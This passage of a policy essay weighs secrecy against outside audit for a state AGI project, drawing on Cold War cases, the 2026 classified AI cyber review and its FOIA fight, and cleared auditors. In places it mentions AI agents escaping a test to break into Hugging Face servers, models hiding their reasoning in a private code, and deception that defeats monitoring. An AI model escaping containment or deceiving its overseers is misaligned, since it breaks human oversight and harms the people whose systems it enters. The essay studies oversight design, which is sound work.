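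Publishing more would not by itself spread power more widely. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions under his proposals, though more people would contribute to the debate beforehand. A commenter on his essay argued that power will go to whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI, and that no existing mechanism could let humanity as a whole choose them. But outsiders who could examine the training would be much more likely to notice if the builders had secretly made the AI loyal to themselves.

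### Closed groups and their mistakes

Secrecy can lead to errors even if nobody involved wants power. Users of an AI system, and even its programmers, usually can't tell why it made a particular recommendation, and outsiders can't see how a national security agency reached its decisions. Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" in Just Security. She adds that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, so people working in secret have a particular need for critics with other perspectives, whom they are particularly unlikely to hear from.

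Deeks writes about agencies that use AI, such as the Defense Department, which has used it to search drone footage for threatening activity. A government that built its own AI would know far more about how the system worked than an agency that bought one. But if it built the AI in a joint venture with technology companies, it would lose them as outside critics. Deeks counts these companies among the outsiders who can restrain the government, because it depends on their expertise and infrastructure. She also looks to foreign allies, who often have some idea of what the American military is developing, and to Congress, which could pass a law on high-risk national security AI or set up a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff.

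The Cold War "missile gap" shows how a closed group can go wrong. In the late 1950s, classified American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, was reading secret studies of how to prevent a surprise attack. A new estimate in September 1961 showed that the gap did not exist. By Ellsberg's account, the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had about forty. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had gone wrong precisely because they had clearances and had read the secret estimates.

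Secrecy wasn't the only cause of the missile gap myth, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in public about missiles he did not have. The US government also corrected the error using secret intelligence that no outside critic could have had. But the correction took years, during which the United States sped up its missile program. Officials also classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret, which prolonged the myth.

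A large project could try to review itself, with good reason. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a dedicated team, separate from the people managing the risks, that would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development. Such a team could see much more than most outsiders. In Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher recalls a friend comparing their audit to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints, which insiders have. Physicists inside the Manhattan Project worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations, and concluded correctly that it would not.

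Internal review is weaker when the answer is unwelcome. The Army and Navy doubted the missile gap at the time, but their dissent had no effect. In 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb program for the Manhattan Project to beat, and he resigned. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. Others at Los Alamos could have learned the same thing and still stayed, so momentum probably mattered as well as secrecy. In both cases insiders noticed the mistake, but no one outside was in a position to make the leaders respond.

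### Do officials classify too much?

All three arguments are stronger if officials routinely hide more than security requires. The best-known official finding that they do comes from the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. It concluded in 1997 that the government kept too many secrets and would protect the important ones better if it had fewer. This was a judgment, and the commission did not estimate how often officials classified information unnecessarily.

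The rulings of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) provide something closer to a measurement of overclassification. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document for release and, if the agency refuses, can eventually appeal to the panel, which is made up of officials from six parts of the executive branch. Since it began work in 1996, the panel has released at least part of most of the documents it has ruled on. Its members have clearances and careers in government, so they are not predisposed against secrecy, yet they usually find that the agency withheld too much.

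That doesn't mean most secrets are unjustified. People appeal when they suspect an agency of withholding too much. Many of the documents are decades old, so an agency may have been right to classify them but wrong to keep them secret for so long. A partial release can be just a few sentences. The panel also never sees documents that an agency should have classified but didn't.

The Information Security Oversight Office used to publish an annual count of classification decisions, which ran to tens of millions. The count showed how much the government classified but not how often it did so wrongly, and a single decision could be as minor as marking an email. Without the count, the office's recent reports can't show whether the volume is rising or falling.

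The appeals are a good reason to doubt an agency's first judgment about what it must withhold, although neither they nor the count was designed to assess AI programs. An AGI project would give officials more reasons to be cautious about releasing information, and outsiders would rarely know which documents to ask for.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project has since gone much further than Kokotajlo's essay. In July 2026 it published Plan A, which recommends delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is written as a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's second principle, after buying time, was "total research transparency". Rival states would let each other see all their AI research, and if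 one objected to something the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

Planned Obsolescence explains that the public, too, could read whatever an AI researcher can read, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers. A limit on how much data could leave the research sites would make the weights harder to smuggle out.

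The planners think this would weaken the incentive to race. Today a company might develop an AI that reasons in a private code, which is harder to monitor than readable English, for fear that a competitor will do so first. Under Plan A, the company would see any competitor's attempt immediately and would have to share any advantage it gained itself. The researcher in Planned Obsolescence adds that outsiders could notice a violation of the rules just by looking, and would no longer have to justify each request for information in advance.

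The planners do not claim that this would keep algorithmic insights secret. They compared three arrangements and made a very rough guess, while admitting that they are not security experts, at how much of the progress in algorithms would leak:

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites, with redacted reports for the public | About 47% |
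| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | About 14% |

An ordinary classified project, whose researchers go home in the evening, best matches the middle row. If the guess is anywhere near right, such a project would leak almost half its insights despite its secrecy, while keeping most of the public from examining its safety.

Plan A would work only if many things went right. Under the plan, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides could audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with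 the hidden remainder, which gives the agreement a time limit. The agreement could also collapse sooner, as the Iran nuclear deal did.

China would have to agree as well. The planners think it might, because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But a tie would also require the United States to give up much of its lead, and its companies to give up the secrets that make them valuable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes, such as when one country wants to continue research that the other considers unsafe.

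Some people worried about AI favor secrecy. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter proposed allowing only researchers with security clearances to know about advanced methods, because sharing ideas freely speeds up research and could let someone build a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Chinese and American officials would monitor each other's labs, but the public would see nothing. Someone on the AI Futures Project's side replied that the restrictions would have some benefits but would probably make the public worse at judging risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that if both governments secretly knew an extremely efficient method, either could run it without the other's knowledge.

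The METR researcher in Planned Obsolescence would welcome total transparency but calls it "a very tall order" and expects the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

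## The classified US tests of frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began using classified tests to review how well private companies' most capable AI models can hack. The companies build and own the models and can publish what they learn about them, so this is not a state AGI project. But it is the closest thing so far to a real test of the conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny, because an intelligence agency judges frontier models in secret and outsiders have sued to find out how. The outsiders also have information that critics of a state project might lack, because President Trump published the order that set up the reviews and people briefed on the rules have described them to reporters.

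A government can keep three parts of such a review secret:

- the test questions, meaning the tasks a model has to attempt
- the threshold, meaning the score at which the government treats a model as a security concern
- the procedure, meaning who does the testing, how long it takes, and who gets early access on what terms

Most of the 2026 dispute over the classified tests is about their procedure. The procedure can be made public while the tests stay secret, just as an exam board can publish its pass mark and its rules on appeals without revealing its questions.

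### What the order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a four-step review.

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
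2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone on the next list.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

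The review is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. In a statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House said "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic suspend two models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), worldwide access ended within ninety minutes, and the department did not lift all its controls until June 30. After this, companies may not feel entirely free to decline a review.

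The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. It is not designed to detect whether a model deceives its testers, the flaw that most worried Kokotajlo. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

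### The fight over the framework

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework, which contains the procedure, was ready. The official would not describe it, and added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

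The next day officials went through the framework with companies they had invited. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings and quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Axios reported in September that even the invited companies were essentially relying on memory for the framework's contents.

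Companies that were not invited knew less about the review, and some people in the industry feared that these firms would stay out of it as a result, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favors the biggest laboratories (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even say that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it to a reporter.

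Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they had accepted and the criteria for access, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. It wanted a quick answer because each new model goes through the review, so the information could be out of date within weeks.

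The White House science office gave the first answer by September 15, releasing 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of them, which are almost entirely blank. They show that the office's director and the US chief technology officer were involved in the discussions, but little else.

That same day the two sides filed a joint report with the court that narrowed the request to the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE, also created under the order, is a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws. On October 30 the government refused to release anything, despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

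The government attached an index of what it was withholding, which Protect Democracy has posted. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), it lists 30 records totaling 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions that the government claims |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
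| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public still can't see which law the government thinks authorizes them. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

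Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. Later that month the administration replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had sent the refusal. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes his removal to a lack of credentials and doesn't mention the lawsuit. It also says Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, which could give the framework's critics another way to obtain it.

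### How did an unclassified document become secret?

The government has not publicly explained how the framework came to be withheld as classified, but there are at least three possibilities.

Officials may have classified the framework after August 3. The Obama administration's order allows an agency to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if the government has never officially made it public. Officials must consider each document separately, and a senior official must take part personally or direct the work. Showing the framework to a few companies in private probably wouldn't count as making it public. If officials did classify it after August 3, the lawsuit may have prompted them to.

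The framework may instead have contained something classified from the start, such as the threshold, and the official who spoke to reporters may have been careless. But the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government said it could release nothing. Withholding the whole framework is hard to justify on security grounds alone. According to Axios, one passage states that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release, and publishing that passage could hardly help an enemy.

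Finally, the companies may have seen a different version from the one in the index. If they saw the same version and it was already classified, only staff with clearances and a need to know could lawfully have read it, and Axios mentions no such restriction in describing the meetings. Most of the 28 messages were emails, and officials are not allowed to put classified information in ordinary email, so either the companies received them on a secure network or someone classified the names later.

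According to Bot Mutiny, officials wrote in the government's letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This wording adds to the confusion because it matches neither the Secret level ("serious" damage) nor the Top Secret level ("exceptionally grave" damage).

A judge can settle some of this by reading the framework in private. But if the judge rejected the classification, the government could still rely on its other exemptions. Exemption 5 looks weak for a finished procedure, because the protection for deliberations generally covers advice given before a decision, not the rules an agency then adopts. The claim of presidential privilege may be stronger. A court could therefore uphold the refusal without deciding whether officials had properly classified the document.

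### What needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Hickok, though critical of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model on them, which would make the score useless. A columnist at Semafor adds that early access may give the government a head start on offensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

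Whether to publish the threshold is a closer call. If the government published an exact score, a developer could adjust a model to fall just below it. But developers need to know early whether a model is likely to qualify, and outsiders need some idea of what the government considers dangerous. The government could keep the test secret but describe in words the kind of attack that a covered model can carry out.

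There is little security reason to hide the procedure. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how many days a review lasts or whether a company can appeal. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the names of the trusted partners, since a list of firms with early access to a powerful hacking model would help a thief choose a target. The government instead justifies withholding the names by saying they come from confidential customer lists. Neither reason would justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners.

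The Semafor columnist offers a different defense of the government, arguing that it knows much less about AI safety than the private sector and has little to hide yet. That may be true, and it would make the secrecy less sinister. But inexperience is a reason to invite criticism, and classification rules forbid officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment.

Some critics object more to the government's power than to its secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill that would put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, where people could see and question it. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summaries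 for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Either measure would have provided some oversight without revealing test questions.

Protect Democracy contrasts the government's secrecy with the response to an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. AI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. The government took twelve weeks to refuse a request for a seven-page procedure. OpenAI's response was not a model of accountability either, since the company could have chosen not to invite the outside investigators, but their findings did not need to be declassified.

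### Silence at the federal testing center

The government also has a civilian body for testing AI, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. It has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which gives no official explanation.

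The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April, the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money.

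As far as anyone has reported, the silence didn't depend on classification. A civilian office can stop publishing, and outsiders then have to request documents without knowing what the office has found. Limits on classification would not prevent this by themselves, so a state AGI project would also need a duty to report.

### Outside assessors and hired auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified benchmark but objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These are private, nonprofit or university-run institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the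 government. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the agencies concerned.

They also have no financial stake in whether a model qualifies, because their government agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Under the proposal, cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and the government's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners. The review would take longer, but the federation considers the delay manageable.

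This would improve on the present arrangement, since the assessors could see and understand the tests. But they would be much less independent of the government than of the companies. The Pentagon pays for many of their contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. An assessor that thought the NSA had made a serious mistake would also need permission to tell the public. In a state AGI project, the same government would be the developer, the customer and the assessors' funder, so the assessors would lose the independence that makes them suitable for testing private models.

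The White House accord of September 2026 relies on private auditors instead. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, met officials on December 3 to set dates, according to CNA (2026). By December 31, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models, and the companies are to announce a process for monitoring whether their models access digital systems in unexpected ways. They promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

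These auditors would have a broader task than the NSA, since they would monitor models' safety as well as their hacking ability. But the accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check companies' compliance. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. None of the milestones CNA lists requires an auditor to publish its findings. A company could still let its auditor publish them, but in a classified program the government would make that decision.

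## Auditors with security clearances

A government could keep an AGI project secret and still open it to cleared auditors, meaning outside reviewers with security clearances. The United States has filled this role with permanent inspectors, a standing panel of scientists, and groups of experts that met to answer a single question.

### Inspectors, standing panels and one-off reviews

Inspectors general investigate the agencies they belong to. The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets them see agency records, subpoena other information they need and take complaints from whistleblowers, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* explains. A project run as a defense contract could come under the Pentagon's inspector general. The Secretary of Defense must send that office's findings to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version within 60 days, without anything that would threaten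 national security.

Inspectors general and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), have less power over secret programs than over ordinary ones. The Secretary of Defense can stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security, but Congress must be notified. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies are generally supposed to withhold information from GAO reviews of core intelligence activities, so if the NSA ran an AGI project, it could keep the GAO out of most of it.

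Both offices also lack the technical depth to test how an AI project manages its risks, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. It suggests a special inspector general, like those for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. The inspector general's staff would try to break the project's safety methods, because a method can appear to work while a larger failure goes unnoticed. Recruiting them would be difficult because few people know both AI and auditing, and the project may have drafted most of the AI companies' researchers.

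AI companies could help train the inspectors. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promised government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. If a state AGI project were a joint venture with OpenAI, though, the company would be equipping its own auditors.

JASON, founded in 1960, is a standing group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who hold clearances and spend part of each summer working on technical questions from the government. In 2006 it concluded that the plutonium cores of most American nuclear weapons would last at least a century, which weakened the case for replacing them quickly. The government published a summary but kept the details secret.

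JASON can understand difficult science and has no product to sell, but it studies only what its sponsors ask and pay for. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract, saying it needed fewer studies, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons stepped in to keep the group going. A government that dislikes JASON's advice can stop asking for it without revoking anyone's clearance. The federally funded research centers proposed as assessors for the NSA's benchmark depend on the government in a similar way.

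A one-off review is quicker to set up. The government clears a few experts and shows them what they need to answer one question. Once they finish, nobody checks whether the answer still holds a year later.

### What an AI auditor would need to see

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for private companies differ in how much the auditor can check without taking the developer's word for it.

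| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of one model and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months, with a partial view inside the models, samples of training logs and interviews with staff | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
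| 3 | Years, with a full view of every model, detailed computing records and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
| 4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

A government could afford these audits. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

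They insist on auditing the whole organization because an accurate audit of one model can give a wrong picture of the developer. A company's public product may be well controlled while an internal model has broader permissions and weaker safeguards. In a secret project every model is internal, so the auditor would have no public product to start from and would need a complete list of models. The best way to check that list is to account for how the project used its computing power. If the records leave three weeks of chip use unexplained, the project may have trained a model it has not disclosed.

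A classified site could meet some of these needs better than a company can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the premises, use monitored devices and divide the audit so that some see only part of it, to protect the developer's secrets. Intelligence agencies already work like this. If the project trained all its large models in a few guarded data centers, its computing would also be easier to account for than a company's, which may be spread across several cloud providers.

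Other auditing requirements conflict with how secret programs operate. The developer shouldn't be able to watch or influence the auditor's tests, but security officers at a classified site monitor everyone who works there. The auditors would need their own computers, monitored by security staff who don't answer to the project. Short-notice inspections are difficult when the program's managers must approve each visitor. Brundage and colleagues also propose paying whistleblowers who reveal unrecorded computing, but a classified project could allow this only if the whistleblowers reported to someone with the right clearance.

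The fourth level requires several audit teams with "no shared dependencies". American auditors could never fully meet this condition, because one government would have granted all their clearances. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at this level may need both security clearances and representatives of more than one country. An ally such as Britain might provide the foreign representatives, but officials who classified the project to keep foreigners out would be reluctant to agree. A classified project could probably reach the second level and much of the third if its leaders wanted to.

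### Five cryptographers and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the US government announced a new system for encrypting telephone calls and other unclassified communications, using a device called the Clipper chip. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key "in escrow" and could use it to listen in with legal authority. The NSA had designed the cipher, SKIPJACK, and classified it Secret. Critics suspected that it had a hidden weakness that would let the government listen in without legal authority.

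To reassure critics of its Clipper encryption chip, the government offered outside experts access to the chip's cipher. *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited eleven experts, provided they got clearances and agreed to report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival system, objected that the other five would see only part of Clipper and that there were "a million other places" to intercept messages.

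The five reviewers published their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* on July 28, about five weeks after their first meeting (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). A full evaluation would have taken many years, so they mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Its designer had explained the reason for each feature. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year.

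The reviewers also ran some of their own tests. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, used a supercomputer at the NSA to check whether the cipher's output looked random. NSA staff helped write and run the tests, and Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer outside the panel, suggested some of them. Denning also looked for a way to attack the cipher with differential cryptanalysis, which works out a key from how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. She found none faster than trying every key.

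The panel reached three conclusions:

1. Nobody was likely to break SKIPJACK by trying every key for 30 to 40 years. Its keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time. Each extra bit doubles the work, and the panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months, so breaking SKIPJACK would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993 only after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.
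2. There was no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut.
3. The cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy, although officials had good reasons to keep the design classified.

Some of the reviewers had ties to the government or the project. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. David Maher worked at AT&T and, during the review, kept working on a telephone device that would use the chip. This doesn't show that either of them softened the findings, but a reader in 1993 had no way to check.

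### What the review left out

The flaw that embarrassed the government was in the part of Clipper meant to guarantee wiretaps. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found it in 1994 without access to the classified details. By his account in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample cards containing a chip that worked like Clipper, and agreed that he could publish what he found. Because the SKIPJACK cipher was secret, he examined how the chip forced its users to give the government a way to decrypt their communications.

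At the start of each conversation, the sending chip produced a 128-bit block of data containing the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation, and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting errors. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. But it didn't have the sender's secret key, so it could check the block only by its checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to the chip until it accepted one, then hold a conversation encrypted with a strong cipher while police recovered only nonsense from the block.

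NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (1994) pointed out that the flaw didn't expose anyone's conversations and that, by Blaze's estimate, finding a false block took 28 minutes, too long for a telephone call. It added that government researchers had known the wiretap feature could be defeated and had accepted this.

The cleared reviewers knew the wiretap feature needed checking, and NSA staff had briefed them on it. They left it for a final report because the government was still designing parts of the escrow system, and all three of their published conclusions were about the cipher. The public therefore had expert assurance about SKIPJACK but none about the wiretaps, which were the government's reason for building Clipper. Until Blaze published, outsiders could not dispute the insiders' decision that the weakness was tolerable.

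Blaze could not have done the work if the NSA hadn't given him the cards, and he couldn't have told anyone whether the cipher contained a hidden weakness. The cleared panel could answer that question, but unlike Blaze, it had its first question chosen by the government.

### After the cipher became public

The government declassified SKIPJACK on June 24, 1998, after giving up on Clipper. Within about a week, Israeli cryptographers found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (simple steps that combine two pieces of data) would let a personal computer break it in seconds. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* that the cipher did not have "a conservative design with a large margin of safety".

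SKIPJACK scrambles each message in 32 rounds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, broke a version with one round missing. They found changes to a message that could never produce certain changes in its encrypted form. Any key that implied such a result had to be wrong, so they could eliminate keys until only the right one was left. The attack needs about 2^78 steps, a quarter of the 2^80 needed to try every key but still far too many to be practical. It doesn't work directly on the full 32 rounds.

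The 1993 panel was therefore right about the full cipher. Its second conclusion held up after open researchers could study the whole design, and its third passed a direct test, since publication did not lead to a break. But the three conclusions did not show how narrow the margin was. The panel could hardly have predicted the attack on 31 rounds, because nobody had yet developed a general method of this kind. Publication lets others keep looking as methods improve, whereas a cleared review is limited to what a few people can see at the time.

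An AI project would be harder to review than SKIPJACK was. Five people could read the whole cipher, and it didn't change afterwards. Nobody can yet read a model's behavior from its weights, and a project might produce several new versions between a panel's first meeting and its report. The SKIPJACK reviewers could rely on the NSA's evaluators partly because the agency had decades of experience with ciphers, but no government has that kind of experience with AGI.

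### Who controls the clearance?

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best-known American adviser to lose his clearance after giving unwelcome advice. He had directed Los Alamos and later chaired the scientific committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and, after a hearing, voted four to one in June 1954 not to restore it, a day before his consulting contract expired.

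The commission based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and his associations with Communists. Some of those associations were real, and he had lied about them to security officers. But the original charges also listed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, so an auditor reading the case would have trouble telling whether he lost his clearance for his past or for his advice. In 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

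The 2025 revocations were more openly political. In January, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop during the 2020 campaign. In April he ordered the same for Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. That order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An auditing firm that depends on classified contracts would notice that one outspoken employee can endanger the whole firm's access.

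Most of these people had already left government, so the revocations kept few of them from work they were doing. It is also unclear how many current reviewers have softened a finding out of fear, since they would be unlikely to admit it. But courts offer little protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should normally leave such decisions to the executive. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked the revocation of whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance but left the government free to try again through its normal procedures.

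Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 Trump fired about seventeen of them without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### Protecting the auditor

Three changes would make a cleared auditor harder to punish. The simplest is a fixed term with removal only for cause. The head of the GAO already has more protection, with a single 15-year term that the President can't cut short. But a fixed term doesn't help an auditor if the government withdraws her clearance, since she would keep her job but lose access to classified material.

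The clearance therefore needs protection as well, perhaps from another branch of government. Members of Congress and federal judges already see classified information through their offices, without a clearance. Congress could give an auditor the same status, or require a judge to confirm any revocation. The government would still need to act quickly against an auditor who was selling secrets, so the law could let it suspend access at once and justify the suspension to the judge within a week. An administration would probably challenge such a law, because in *Egan* the Court traced the President's control over classified information to the Constitution.

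An auditor could also have the right to publish a short summary. The project could object to particular facts by a deadline, but not to the conclusion. The SKIPJACK reviewers agreed with the government before they started that they would report publicly, which was better than asking permission after finding problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors of private companies assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. A cleared auditor could do the same in public by stating that the project had refused to show her its training logs, which would reveal almost nothing to a rival.

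### Britain's commissioner

Britain has a stronger form of cleared oversight. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, supervises surveillance by the intelligence agencies and police. He serves a three-year term, and the Prime Minister normally can't remove him without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. He or another judicial commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, except in emergencies. He has inspectors and a panel of technical advisers.

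Despite these powers, MI5, the domestic security service, misled the commissioners about how it handled the data it collected. The law required MI5 to limit who could see and copy the data and to delete what it no longer needed. In 2019 MI5 told the commissioner, then Sir Adrian Fulford, that it could not be sure one of its computer systems met these requirements. Fulford called MI5's past handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". The judges had been relying on MI5's assurances that it followed the rules when they approved warrants. In 2023 a tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ruled that MI5 had been breaking the rules since late 2014.

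MI5 could not keep working unless the commissioner's office approved its warrants, so once he knew about the problem, he could send in inspectors and insist on repairs. But he depended on MI5 to tell him about it. The Home Secretary described it to Parliament only in general terms that May, and the details came out in June because Liberty, a civil liberties group, was suing the government. A frontier AI project could hide much more than MI5 did, since its models might deceive the project's own staff.

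### Scoring the mechanism

The three American kinds of cleared auditor answer the five questions differently.

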